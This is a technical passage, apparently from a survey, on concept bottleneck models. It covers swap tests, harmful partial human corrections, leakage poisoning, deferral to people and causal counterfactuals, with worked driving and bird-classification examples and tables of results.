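$$L_{\text{past}}(p)\;\le\;L_{\text{past}}(q)\;+\;\gamma\sum_{x}\sum_{c}\big|\,p(c\mid x)-q(c\mid x)\,\big|$$

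where $L_{\text{past}}$ is the average label loss on all earlier tasks and the sum over $x$ covers their training images. The constant $\gamma$ is large if either model gives some correct label a very low probability, because the loss is a logarithm. A fall from 0.90 to 0.88 raises the loss by only 0.02, but a fall from 0.04 to 0.02 raises it by 0.69.

The bound applies whether or not the earlier concepts were right, so rehearsal preserves a shortcut just as well as a correct concept. Without annotations, COOL scored no better on unseen combinations than the other methods (4.9% for digits and 25.6% for objects). It needs a few examples annotated with true concept values to learn the right concepts.

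The table compares COOL with DER, a method that stores the model's old label predictions. The results are for annotations on 1% of the training examples, which the researchers put at about 30 per digit task and 12 per object task.

| | Labels, training tasks | Concepts, training tasks | Labels, unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: DER | 76.2% | 49.3% | 7.3% |
| Digits: COOL | 67.9% | 77.7% | 53.2% |
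| Objects: DER | 73.3% | 19.1% | 24.9% |
| Objects: COOL | 83.2% | 85.9% | 91.1% |

DER had the same annotations but didn't retain what it learned from them. Its concept accuracy on digits was 49.3%, which is what we would expect if it read every odd digit correctly and every even digit incorrectly, as the shift of 5 would cause it to do.

Among the digit models, DER has the highest label accuracy on the training tasks but fails on nearly every new combination. COOL does much better on new combinations but still gets almost half of them wrong, and raising the annotated share to 10% improved its accuracy only to 57.1%. COOL's result on objects is more convincing, because its high score on unseen combinations comes with a concept accuracy of 85.9%.

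### Swapping parts between models

When no new task is available, concepts can be tested on the original one. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez train several CBMs that differ only in their random seed, then pair the extractor of one with the label predictor of another. If "hooked beak" means the same thing in both models, the new pair should work almost as well as the originals. The swap fails if each extractor has learned its own way of encoding the labels, because a label predictor trained with one extractor can't decode another's output.

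For extractor $g_b$ and label predictor $f_a$, the swap drop is

$$\Delta_{b \to a} = \text{accuracy of } f_a(g_a(x)) \;-\; \text{accuracy of } f_a(g_b(x))$$

On CUB, five jointly trained models with a concept weight of $\lambda = 1$ averaged 70.7% accuracy, and the 20 swapped pairs averaged 70.2%. The 0.5-point drop suggests that the five extractors use their concepts in nearly the same way.

Individual drops are harder to interpret, because the formula compares the swapped pair with the model that supplied the label predictor. One of the five extractors was weak and reached only 67.5% with its own label predictor. With the label predictor of a model that had scored 71.6%, it reached 66.9%. The formula gives a drop of 4.7 points, but only 0.6 points come from changing the label predictor. Comparing each swapped pair with the *extractor's* original model would better measure how well the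 parts fit together.

The researchers also checked whether the label predictors relied on how many concepts were present instead of which ones. They gave the predictors true concept values but shuffled the order of the concepts. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%, which is chance level for 200 species, so the predictors did rely on which concepts were present.

### Weak concept supervision and multi-head training

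The synthetic images of coloured shapes gave a very different result when $\lambda$ was small. The task has five classes, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy. Each row averages over five models, except for the swapped accuracy, which averages over 20 pairs of models. "Multi-head" is a training method the researchers propose as a remedy.

| $\lambda$ | Training | Own label predictor | Swapped | Concepts matching annotations | Label predictor given true concepts |
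|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 1 | multi-head | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 0.1 | ordinary | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| 0.1 | multi-head | 100% | 48.6% | 62.3% | 48.2% |
| 0.01 | ordinary | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |
| 0.01 | multi-head | 100% | 27.1% | 52.9% | 29.2% |

At $\lambda = 0.01$, ordinary joint training produced models that classified almost every image correctly, but swapped pairs did no better than guessing. The label predictors did little better when given the true concepts, so they had learned to use only their own extractor's code. The researchers attribute the wide variation between individual pairs (a standard deviation of 24.5 points) to codes that happen to agree for a few pairs.

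Multi-head training tries to prevent such private codes by training one extractor with several label predictors, called heads. For each example, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} L_Y\big(f_r(g(x)),\,y\big)\;+\;\lambda\,L_C\big(g(x),\,c\big)$$

with $R = 5$ label predictors $f_r$. The extractor should gain little from a code that only one of them can read. But linear label predictors that receive the same input tend to converge to the same weights, so five of them would act like one. To keep them different, training hides a random 20% of the concept values from each.

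At $\lambda = 0.1$, this nearly doubled the swapped accuracy, but it improved the concepts much less. Every image has one of three shapes, one of three colours, one of two sizes and one of two positions, so exactly four of the ten concepts are present. An extractor that always predicted "absent" would match 60% of the annotations, and the multi-head extractors matched 62.3%, possibly because all five label predictors train with the same extractor and can all learn the same code. The method may therefore make codes more alike across models without making the concepts right.

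An extended version also measures how accurately the extractor detects each concept and penalises label predictors for relying on those it detects least accurately. It brought swapped accuracy at $\lambda = 0.1$ to 50.5%, but on CUB it lowered the accuracy of the original models from 70.7% to 69.2%. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 fixed the problem completely, and neither version came close to that. All of these models had annotations for every training image, so nothing prevented the use of a higher $\lambda$. The experiments do not show how well multi-head training works where annotations are scarce.

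### Faults that survive a swap

Swapping label predictors between models reveals only differences between their concept extractors, so it misses any error the extractors share. It reveals nothing about neuro-symbolic predictors with a fixed rule, because their label predictors are identical and swapping them leaves every model unchanged.

A learned label predictor can also hide an extractor's fault if the fault doesn't affect the task. Suppose a driving model learns to stop whenever the extractor reports either concept. Its label predictor works equally well with a correct extractor, with Merge and with Swap. All three would pass the swap test on the old task, but Merge and Swap would still fail the emergency rule.

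Independent training runs often make the same mistake, such as reading the digit 4 as a 9, and different neuro-symbolic systems can also share shortcuts. On CUB, all five extractors started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same annotations. If they all infer tail colour from the bird's head, their label predictors are interchangeable.

A failed swap can also be misleading. Two models that learned unnamed concepts may have learned the same ones in a different order, and these would then need to be matched before swapping. When the concepts are named, a large drop after swapping is stronger evidence that something is wrong, and the test needs no annotations beyond those used in training. If the drop is small, the learned concepts still need to be compared with the true concept values.

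### Are correct concepts enough?

Marconato and colleagues argue that a system will give the right label on any new task that uses the same concepts if the extractor reports the true concept values, someone supplies the correct new rule, and the system applies that rule exactly. This assumes that the extractor still works on the new task's images and that the concept set contains everything the new rule needs. For example, if an ambulance must now stop for cyclists as well as pedestrians, even a perfect pedestrian detector is not enough, because the system also needs a concept for cyclists.

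The argument doesn't cover models that have to learn how to reason. In *Grounding vs. Compositionality*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) ask whether such models can handle new combinations once they have learned the right symbols (grounding). They used images of logic puzzles such as sudoku, where no digit can repeat within a row or column.

Their "grounding-only" model learns to turn the image into a finished solution in one step. The alternative starts with a probability for each digit in each cell. It repeatedly adjusts these probabilities to satisfy the rules better and moves towards a definite choice, and training rewards it for being close to the solution at every step. Both models recognised about 95% of the digits they had trained on. The researchers then tested them on three kinds of new puzzle:

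| Change from training to test | Solved in one step | Solved iteratively |
|---|---|---|
| Clues use the digits 5 to 9 instead of 0 to 4 | 8% | 62% |
| Arithmetic rules instead of only "all different" | 22% | 52% |
| Hard puzzles that need longer chains of deduction | 4% | 36% |

Shahid and Rothe conclude that grounding is necessary but not sufficient. The differences are large, but they don't fully support that conclusion, and the test on new digits had only 50 puzzles. The one-step model had no separate reasoning procedure, so its failure may show only that solving a puzzle in one step is hard. An exact solver given the correct digits would have solved all of these puzzles.

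The test on new digits doesn't test correct concepts either, because both models named almost none of the new digits correctly. The iterative model still solved 31 of the 50 puzzles. Shahid and Rothe explain that its internal vectors for different digits stayed distinct enough to tell the digits apart, which is all the "all different" rule requires. This counts against their claim that grounding is necessary, at least for rules that don't depend on which digit is which.

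A learned reasoner can receive perfect concepts and still fail on a new task. Shahid and Rothe trained a version of the iterative model that received the true symbols instead of an image. It solved an average of eight fewer puzzles out of 50 than the version that had to read the images, and its score for satisfying the rules was 0.45, compared with 0.76. They suspect that learning from uncertain readings made the reasoning more robust, but they did not test this.

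Running the label predictor on the true concept values from the new task helps show why a reused model fails. Errors that remain come from the label predictor or from missing concepts, so a better concept extractor won't remove them.

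## Correcting concepts by hand: when it helps and when it harms

In a test, a developer can replace every predicted concept with its true value. A radiologist correcting a model at work will change only one or two, so the label predictor receives a mix of the radiologist's values and the concept extractor's.

### The procedure and the intervention curve

After someone picks a concept and replaces its value, only the label predictor runs again. If $S$ is the set of corrected concepts, $c_i$ the true value of concept $i$ and $\hat c_i$ the predicted one, the label predictor receives

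$$\hat c^{(S)}_i = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ \hat c_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the label predictor takes probabilities, a corrected concept is entered as 1 or 0. If it takes logits, the builder has to decide beforehand which logit value means "present".

Researchers usually simulate the person making corrections by taking the replacement values from the annotations. They correct one more concept at a time on every test image and plot label accuracy against the number of concepts corrected. The curve starts at the model's accuracy with no corrections and ends at its accuracy with all concepts set to their annotated values.

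Koh and colleagues presented such corrections as a main attraction of CBMs, and found that the training regime and architecture affect how much the corrections help. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) report in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that joint training gives higher accuracy before any correction, but corrections then improve it less. Leakage is a likely reason, because a correction overwrites the extra information in a concept's value along with any error.

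Intervention curves for CUB can look better than they would with a real person's corrections. The concept annotations are set by majority vote within each species, so a simulated correction supplies the value typical of the species, even when a person couldn't see the feature in the photograph.

### Which concept to correct first

Each correction takes somebody's time, so Koh and colleagues asked whether a model could request the most informative concept. Shin and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which concept to correct. On CUB, halving the label error took 43 corrections when concepts were picked at random, and 12 when the concept with a predicted probability closest to 0.5 was picked each time.

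Choosing at random which concepts to correct is slow because most of them are already right. At the error rates that Koh and colleagues reported, about four of a bird's 112 concepts are wrong, and 20 random picks would include fewer than one of those four on average.

The gap is smaller when a person corrects related concepts together. For example, someone who looks at the wing can correct all the wing-colour concepts at once. CUB's concepts form 28 such groups. Halving the error took corrections to 11 groups when they were chosen at random and seven when they were chosen by uncertainty.

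An uncertain concept isn't necessarily an important one. Suppose the driving model gives a red light a probability of 0.99 and a pedestrian a probability of 0.5. The pedestrian is more uncertain, but if there really is a red light, the car has to stop either way. Another of the methods scores each concept by how much a correction would be expected to change the label probabilities:

$$s_i = (1-\hat c_i)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat y_{i=0}\,\|\,\hat y\big) + \hat c_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat y_{i=1}\,\|\,\hat y\big)$$

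Here $\hat y$ is the current set of label probabilities, and $\hat y_{i=0}$ and $\hat y_{i=1}$ are the probabilities after setting concept $i$ to "absent" or "present". In the example, the red light scores 0.0245 and the pedestrian 0.0035, so this method selects the red light for checking first. The model is probably right about the red light, but if it is wrong, correcting it would lower the probability of "stop" from 0.995 to 0.5.

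This score worked best on SkinCon, a medical dataset, although its lead over random choice was smaller than the best method's lead on CUB. With $k$ concepts, it takes $2k+2$ runs of the label predictor, or 226 for the 112 bird concepts usually used with CUB. If the predictor is a single layer of weights, these runs take little time compared with the time an expert spends.

The best-performing method starts with the concept whose prediction is furthest from the truth, but it needs the true values in advance, so it serves only as a benchmark. The practical methods rely on the model's own probabilities and can miss confident errors. If Merge mistakes a pedestrian for a red light with high confidence, choosing by uncertainty gives no reason to check either concept.

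### A true correction that makes the car go

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing and there is no red light. Merge outputs (1, 0), meaning a red light and no pedestrian, and the car correctly stops. A passenger reads that the car stopped for a red light, sees none, and corrects the red-light concept.

| | Red light corrected first | Pedestrian corrected first |
|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | (1, 0): stop | (1, 0): stop |
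| After one correction | (0, 0): go (wrong) | (1, 1): stop |
| After both corrections | (0, 1): stop | (0, 1): stop |

The car now drives at the pedestrian, even though the rule and the passenger's correction are both right. Merge had made two errors that cancelled out, and the passenger corrected only one. Correcting the red light first is dangerous, but passengers would naturally do so because the display shows the red light as the reason for stopping.

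Under this rule, adding missed hazards before removing false ones is always safe. If the true scene contains a hazard, the first correction sets it to "present" and the car keeps stopping. Other rules need a different order, and there may be no simple order for a learned label predictor.

Leakage can cause harm even when the person only confirms a prediction. In the earlier fur example, confirming that an animal of class B has fur changes the value from 0.65 to 1, and the model then assigns the animal to class A.

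### Measuring intervention harm

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, define the harm of correcting a set of concepts $S$ as

$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing$$

where $R_S$ is the average label loss after correcting the concepts in $S$ and $R_\varnothing$ is the loss without any correction. If the model has a residual pathway, its values stay as they were. A positive $\eta(S)$ is partial harm if some concepts remain uncorrected and endpoint harm if $S$ contains them all.

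With Merge and four equally common scenes, the car makes no wrong decisions before correction. Correcting "red light" everywhere makes it decide wrongly in the scenes with a lone pedestrian, so the harm is 0.25 if the loss counts wrong decisions. Correcting both concepts brings the harm back to zero, so a test that corrects all concepts at once would miss this harm.

The fur example has endpoint harm, because "fur" is the model's only concept and correcting it everywhere erases the difference between the classes.

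### Why good information measures don't rule out harm

Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage, sufficiency and localisation, concern how much information each part of the representation contains. Verghese and colleagues prove that harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

Their proof constructs a task with one named concept $C$ and one factor $U$ that is missing from the concept set. Both are independent coin flips, and the label is the number $Y = C + bU$ with $b > 1$. The extractor gets $C$ wrong with probability $p$. The residual records whether $U$ matches the *predicted* concept, rather than storing $U$ directly. The label predictor recovers $U$ by comparing this record with the concept value it receives.

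Take $b = 10$ and an input with $C = 1$ and $U = 0$, so the correct label is 1. The extractor predicts $C = 0$, and the residual records "same". The label predictor computes $U = 0$ and outputs 0, which is off by 1. A person then corrects the concept to $C = 1$. The residual still records "same", so the label predictor now computes $U = 1$ and outputs 11, which is off by 10.

The correction raises the average squared error from $p$ to $b^2p$, so the harm is $(b^2-1)p$. With $p = 0.01$ and $b = 10$, the error rises from 0.01 to 1. The residual is only 0.08 bits short of the one bit that sufficiency requires. This gap shrinks towards zero as $p$ falls, but a large enough $b$ can still make the harm arbitrarily large.

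The correction makes the errors larger, but the label is still wrong in 1% of cases, so measuring accuracy wouldn't reveal the harm. The harm can be unlimited only if the label has an unlimited range. The theorem shows that the two conditions don't guarantee safe corrections, but experiments would have to show whether trained models store information in such an awkward way.

### Training on partial corrections

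Verghese and colleagues write $L_{\text{int}}$ for Espinosa Zarlenga's extra training term, the label loss after correcting every concept. It would penalise the model in their proof, but it places no direct limit on the loss when only some concepts are correct. They therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the label worse:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\big)\Big]$$

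Here $\ell_S$ is the label loss on one example after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. Suppose the loss on an image is 0.1 at first, 0.7 after one correction and 0.05 after two. $L_{\text{int}}$ includes only the final 0.05. $L_{\text{mono}}$ adds a penalty of 0.6 for the first correction and none for the second.

There are too many possible steps to include them all, so training samples five for each batch, with a random number of concepts already corrected. The monotonic loss can change the residual and the label predictor but not the concept predictions, because otherwise the extractor could lower the penalty by making its concepts less accurate. This restriction also means the method can't repair the driving example, where the rule is fixed and there is no residual.

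A synthetic task with five named concepts has 120 possible orders of correction, few enough to test them all. Without $L_{\text{int}}$ or the monotonic loss, 84% of the orders passed through a state worse than no correction. Adding the monotonic loss to $L_{\text{int}}$ reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. Harmful orders were more common when the label depended more on unnamed concepts, but the largest partial harm did not increase.

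For CUB, they built 80 sets of 50 concepts from 312 attributes annotated separately for each photograph, so corrections described the individual bird rather than its species. They trained three models with a residual pathway on each set and tested them by correcting concepts in the same 512 random orders.

Training with $L_{\text{int}}$ reduced the average endpoint harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so correcting all 50 concepts now helped slightly. Partial harm remained:

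| | With $L_{\text{int}}$ | With $L_{\text{int}}$ and $L_{\text{mono}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with a state worse than no correction | 91.2% | 51.4% |
| Largest partial harm, averaged over models | 0.0054 | 0.0004 |
| Label accuracy without corrections | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Mean squared error of the concepts | 0.156 | 0.146 |

Label accuracy was 77.9% without either loss, so the protection did not reduce it. It did make the concepts somewhat less accurate, since their error was 0.141 without either loss.

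The 91.2% counts any increase in the average loss above $10^{-8}$, so it doesn't show how large the harm is. An increase of 0.0054 lowers the typical probability of the right species by about half a percent, and an increase of 0.0004 lowers it by 0.04%. These are averages over 2,374 test photographs, and a small average increase can hide serious harm to a few of them, as it would for lone pedestrians if they were rare.

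An order also counts as harmful if just one of its 49 intermediate states is worse than no correction. That state might come after 30 corrections, which few people would ever make. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that people don't correct concepts in random order, and that some of the tested states are implausible combinations of concepts. They suspect that such combinations are one cause of the harm. For example, if a person changes one of two concepts that always occur together, the label predictor receives a pair it never saw in training. (Some methods try to avoid this by adjusting related concepts automatically.)

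A builder can test the corrections people are most likely to make. A model with 112 concepts has 112 possible single corrections and 6,216 possible pairs, and each test runs only the label predictor. Recording the results for the worst images as well as the average shows whether some true corrections turn a right label into a wrong one.

### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Corrections should be most useful when an image, such as a noisy X-ray, is poor but a person can still read it. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found that models with extra information channels often fail in this situation.

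In a concept embedding model, even the vector for a corrected concept depends on the image. If the image is noisy, the vector may be unlike any the label predictor was trained on, and correcting the concept doesn't fix this. This effect is called leakage poisoning. In one experiment, salt-and-pepper noise turned scattered pixels, at most 10% of each test image, black or white. Even with all concepts corrected, the embedding model was much less accurate on these images than on clean ones.

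A plain CBM doesn't have this problem. Correcting a concept sets it to the same constant for every image, so once all concepts are correct, noisy and clean images give the same accuracy. But that accuracy is low if the concept set is incomplete.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After a person corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that has only those true values. If each of the two driving hazards is present in half of the scenes, independently of the other, someone who knows only about the red light can decide correctly in 75% of scenes. A model with a corrected "red light" concept should do at least as well, however noisy the camera is.

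This standard does not rule out harm. Correcting only the red light in Merge reduces its accuracy from 100% to 75%, which exactly meets the bound.

Their own design, MixCEM, splits each concept vector into a constant part and a part that depends on the image. The vector for "present" is

$$c_i^{+} = \bar c_i^{+} + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i^{+}(x)$$

and the one for "absent" has the same form. Here $\bar c_i^{+}$ is the same for every image, $r_i^{+}(x)$ is the residual, and $H(\hat p_i)$ is the entropy of the predicted concept probability in bits. At a probability of 0.98, the residual keeps 86% of its strength. At 0.6 it keeps only 3%, so the vector is almost constant, as in a plain CBM. The design relies on the observation that concept predictions tend to be less certain on unfamiliar images.

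Training also drops residuals at random and adds the label loss for a version that uses only the constant vectors and the true concepts, which prepares the label predictor to work without the residuals. After training, the researchers adjust the concept probabilities on separate data to better reflect the model's actual uncertainty.

On clean images, MixCEM is about as accurate as a concept embedding model:

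| Label accuracy without corrections | Plain CBM | Concept embedding model | MixCEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, all 112 concepts | 71.0% | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| CUB, a quarter of the concepts | 56.5% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| AwA2, all 85 concepts | 87.5% | 91.1% | 89.9% |
| AwA2, a tenth of the concepts | 76.3% | 90.1% | 88.7% |

When concepts were corrected on noisy images, MixCEM did better than the other designs that can handle missing concepts. Its largest improvement over concept embedding models was about 48%, on AwA2 with a tenth of the dataset's concepts. MixCEM also stayed near or above the minimum standard on most datasets. The main exception was CIFAR-10, whose concept annotations came from CLIP and were often unreliable.

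Without those corrections, MixCEM can still lose much of its accuracy on noisy images. On CUB with a quarter of the concepts, noise in 5% of pixels reduced its accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7%, compared with 24.1% for the concept embedding model. Correcting every concept didn't always bring accuracy back to its level on clean images, because the residual had contained information about unnamed concepts. A person also can't make the corrections if the noise prevents them from recognising the concepts.

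The entropy term helps only if the extractor becomes uncertain. An extractor that relies on the background may be confidently wrong when a bird appears in a new setting, and the residual then stays at nearly full strength. On the shuffled CUB backgrounds, MixCEM did better than most other designs with extra channels, but a probabilistic CBM was more accurate than MixCEM with the full concept set and no corrections.

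MixCEM still responded well to corrections when the weight on concept supervision was zero, as long as training included the loss on the constant vectors. A model can therefore learn to use true concept values well without learning to predict them. A rising intervention curve is good evidence that the label predictor uses true concept values well, but the extractor's concepts still need a separate check.

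### When the person is wrong

These experiments all assume that the person's values are right. If an extractor gets 3% of 112 concepts wrong and a person gets 5% wrong, replacing every prediction raises the average number of errors from about 3.4 to 5.6. Shin and colleagues found that a single wrong concept increased the label error on CUB by 25%.

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model to decide when to ask. Every concept, and the label itself, gets an additional output that means "defer to the person". In simplified form, the loss for each decision is

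$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model answers and is wrong} \\ d & \text{if it defers and the person is right} \\ d + 1 & \text{if it defers and the person is wrong} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the cost of asking, and a right answer from the model costs nothing. Deferring pays when the model's chance of error exceeds the person's by more than $d$. If the model is wrong 20% of the time on similar images and the person 5%, it should defer at a cost of 0.1 but not at 0.2. To learn this, the model needs a record of the person's answers on training images, including the wrong ones.

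Deferral helped most where the concept set was incomplete. One test used CIFAR-10 photographs with 16 concepts too broad to distinguish a deer from a cat. With no penalty for deferring and a person who made no concept errors, the model and the person together got 98.4% of labels right, and the model predicted 81.6% of the labels itself. Accuracy was 91.9% if the model could defer only labels and 90.7% if it could defer only concepts. With a deferral penalty of 0.5, accuracy fell to 82.9%, about the level of an ordinary CBM.

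The CUB experiment was closer to real use because the simulated person made concept errors, based on how certain the annotators had been. Deferring concepts then did not improve label accuracy over deferring only the label. When the penalty for deferring was low, label accuracy was nearly 100%, but only because the model passed almost every label to a simulated person who could identify all 200 species perfectly.

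One photograph of a sparrow shows how selective deferral could help. The model deferred to a simulated person on five of the 112 concepts, including underparts hidden by grass and a back that was barely visible. The person got some of the five wrong, but the answers still corrected the model's label. In other photographs, the person made mistakes about features that were out of view, which expertise would not prevent.

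A model trained this way learns the strengths of a particular person. Pugnana and colleagues considered only one expert at a time and penalized questions about concepts as much as questions about labels, although naming a bird is usually harder than describing its beak. *DeCoDe* (2025), another concept-based deferral design, is also based on the premise that people differ in expertise and familiarity with the task, so deferring to a person isn't always safer. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that even moderate noise in the training annotations makes later corrections less effective.

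Training a model to choose when to request human input doesn't remove the harm from correcting only some concepts. The loss counts mistakes in each concept separately and doesn't measure whether a right answer about one concept improves the predicted label. A model could still request input only about the red light, receive a correct answer and drive on towards the pedestrian.

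## Asking what would change if a concept were different

People correct a concept when they believe the model misread the scene. They also change concepts when they accept the model's reading but want to know what would happen in a different scene. For example, a passenger might ask whether the car would still have stopped if the light had been green, and a patient might ask whether removing a bone spur would lower the arthritis grade.

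Asking what would change if a concept were different can mean two things. The first is what the model would output if the concept had another value, which anyone can find by changing the value and running the label predictor again. The second is what the right label would be if the property itself changed in the world. The model's new output can be used to answer the second question only under certain conditions.

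### Seeing a value and setting it

Causal theory has a notation for such changes, the do-operator. The expression $do(c = 0)$ means that someone sets $c$ to 0, which cuts $c$ off from whatever normally determines it and leaves everything else running as before. This differs from observing that $c$ is 0. Suppose $c$ is 1 when cars are waiting in the next lane and 0 otherwise, and that the cars wait whenever the light is red and drive whenever it is green. If you see them driving, you can infer that the light is green. But if a tow truck removes them while they are waiting, the light stays red.

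In an ordinary CBM, replacing a concept's value is a do-operation on the model. It cuts the concept off from the image, and no other concept changes. For the resulting label to be right about the world too, four things must hold:

- The concept has its intended meaning.
- The property really affects the label. Koh and colleagues point out that CBMs do not require this. Setting "red breast" may change a model's answer from one species to another, but painting a bird red doesn't change its species.
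- The label predictor responds to the concept as strongly as the true label does.
- The label predictor's other inputs change as they would in the world. Concepts that depend on the property should change with it and the others should stay the same, and this also applies to any residual pathway.

For the last condition, *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) calls for a reliable causal model of the physical mechanisms connecting the concepts.

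### Right concepts with a wrong effect

Let $c_1$ be "red light" and $c_2$ "cars stopped in the next lane". The car must stop exactly when the light is red, so the true label is $y = c_1$. Suppose the extractor recognises both concepts perfectly, even in scenes where they differ, but the two always agree in the training data. A linear label predictor can then learn

$$\text{score} = w\,c_1 + (1-w)\,c_2$$

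with any $w$ from 0 to 1. The score is 1 when both concepts are present and 0 when both are absent, so every such predictor fits the data perfectly.

Changing $c_1$ from 1 to 0 while keeping $c_2$ at 1 lowers the score by $w$, but the true effect is 1. With $w = 0.3$, the score is still 0.7, so a car that brakes when the score is above 0.5 would still stop. Its passenger would wrongly conclude that the red light hardly mattered.

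Concept accuracy and leakage scores can't reveal this fault, because the concepts are perfect. The training data don't determine $w$, so its value depends on the training procedure. A penalty on squared weights splits the weight equally between the two concepts, and so does gradient descent that starts both weights at zero. A penalty on absolute weights is the same for every $w$ in this range, because the two weights always add up to 1. The size of the reported effect can therefore depend on the optimiser or penalty.

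Adding training images with a red light, an empty next lane and the label "stop" would determine $w$, because the predictor gives them a score of 1 only if $w = 1$. A correct hand-written rule also avoids the problem, since the model then has no weights to learn.

### A right label predictor with a wrong concept

The reverse can also happen. Suppose the label predictor has $w = 1$, but the extractor infers red lights from stopped cars in the next lane. Setting "red light" to 0 inside the model lowers the score by 1, which is the true effect. But if the light turned green and the cars hadn't moved yet, the extractor would still detect a red light and the score would not change.

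Changing a value inside the model and changing the scene in front of the camera can thus have different effects on the same model. The table gives the drop in the score, or in the true label, when the light changes and the cars are still there:

| | Right concepts, $w = 0.3$ | Wrong "red light" concept, $w = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sets "red light" to 0 in the model | 0.3 | 1 |
| The light turns green and the model runs again | 0.3 | 0 |
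| True label | 1 | 1 |

If the first two numbers in a column differ, the error is in the extractor. If they match but differ from the third, the error is in the label predictor. This comparison requires pairs of inputs that differ in only one property.

### Removing hidden influences from the concepts

A confounder is a hidden factor that affects both the image and the concept annotations. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, give the example of a photograph of a Pelagic Cormorant. Because of the picture's colour and reflections, the annotator marked the bird's back and upper tail as definitely green, although the species averages for green back and green upper tail are only 0.12 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. An extractor trained on such annotations may learn to treat a colour cast as evidence of a green back.

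They model each annotation as

$$c = f_1(y) + h(u) + \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is the species, $u$ the confounder and $\varepsilon$ random noise. If the confounder is independent of the species, its contribution averages out to the same constant for every species. Bahadori and Heckerman therefore train the extractor on the average annotation for each species, and then train the label predictor on the extractor's output. They adapted the idea from instrumental variables, a technique that isolates a causal effect by using only the variation explained by something unrelated to the confounder. Here the label plays that role.

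The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that the confounder is independent of the label, which may not hold for cormorants. If photographers usually find them on water, reflections will affect the species average too. The second is that the label causes the concepts. That is reasonable for birds, because species determines plumage, but not for driving, where a concept (the red light) determines the label (the decision to stop).

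It also doesn't help with the two concepts that always agree. Both average 1 in "stop" scenes and 0 in "go" scenes, so the averages leave $w$ as undetermined as the original values did.

On synthetic data built to satisfy the assumptions, the method brought the estimated concepts closer to the true ones. Without it, adding more data did not remove the bias. On CUB, the right species was among the model's top five guesses for 49.3% of photographs, up from 39.5%. The extractor's predictions also agreed better with the species averages (the correlation rose from 0.406 to 0.508), but this is to be expected because the extractor learned from those averages.

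The bird experiments do not compare the concepts' effects with known causes. Averaging also removes differences between individual birds. For an Ivory Gull whose back colour the annotators could not judge, the method predicted 0.08 for "green back", close to the species average of 0.06. That prediction is probably right, but it reflects the species and gives no information about how this bird differs from other Ivory Gulls.

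### Updating related concepts

When a person tells an ordinary CBM that a bird is mainly yellow, its prediction for a yellow crown stays the same. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, make the model update related concepts as well. For each image, their network predicts an average logit $\mu_i$ for every concept and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the logits vary together. If a person moves the logit of concept 1 to $\eta_1'$, the average logit of concept 2 becomes

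$$\mu_2 + \frac{\Sigma_{21}}{\Sigma_{11}}\,(\eta_1' - \mu_1)$$

Suppose the logit for "mainly yellow" has a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, the logit for "yellow crown" has a mean of −0.5 (a probability of 0.38), and their covariance is 0.8. Moving the "mainly yellow" logit to 2 raises the "yellow crown" logit by $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$, to 1.9, and the probability to 0.87. To avoid unreasonably large shifts, the method keeps the new logit within a 99% confidence region around the model's original prediction.

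Before any correction, label accuracy on CUB was 69.9%, compared with 67.7% for a CBM with hard concepts. Corrections then raised concept and label accuracy faster, especially the first few. Havasi and colleagues' design, which predicts concepts in sequence, matched or overtook the new one only when people had corrected nearly all the concepts, and it took 15 times as long to run. (In another design, which *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes, a separate network learns to update all concepts after a change to one.)

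The method assumes that the logits depend on one another linearly. It has no causal graph to check, because covariance has no direction. That is fine for corrections, since learning that a bird is mainly yellow is evidence about its crown. It can give wrong answers about changes in the world. Suppose the model has learned that red lights and stopped cars always go together, and both are present:

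| Change in the world | True effect | Ordinary CBM | CBM that updates correlated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light turns green and the cars drive off | 1 | $w$ | 1 |
| A tow truck removes the cars | 0 | $1-w$ | 1 |

Updating both concepts gives the right answer for the light for any $w$. For the tow truck, it increases the error unless $w$ is 0, because the model treats the missing cars as evidence of a green light. Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested only corrections, so we cannot tell from their results how often such errors would occur.

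### Updating the residual pathway

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) extends the covariance matrix to unnamed residual variables. Correcting a concept therefore also updates the residual, which most earlier designs left unchanged. Training adds a version of Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term for fully corrected concepts, so that the label predictor doesn't learn to ignore corrections.

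The extension recovers most of the accuracy lost to an incomplete concept set:

| Label accuracy without corrections | Stochastic CBM | Concept embedding model | Residual stochastic CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 22 concepts | 49.0% | 64.8% | 68.2% |
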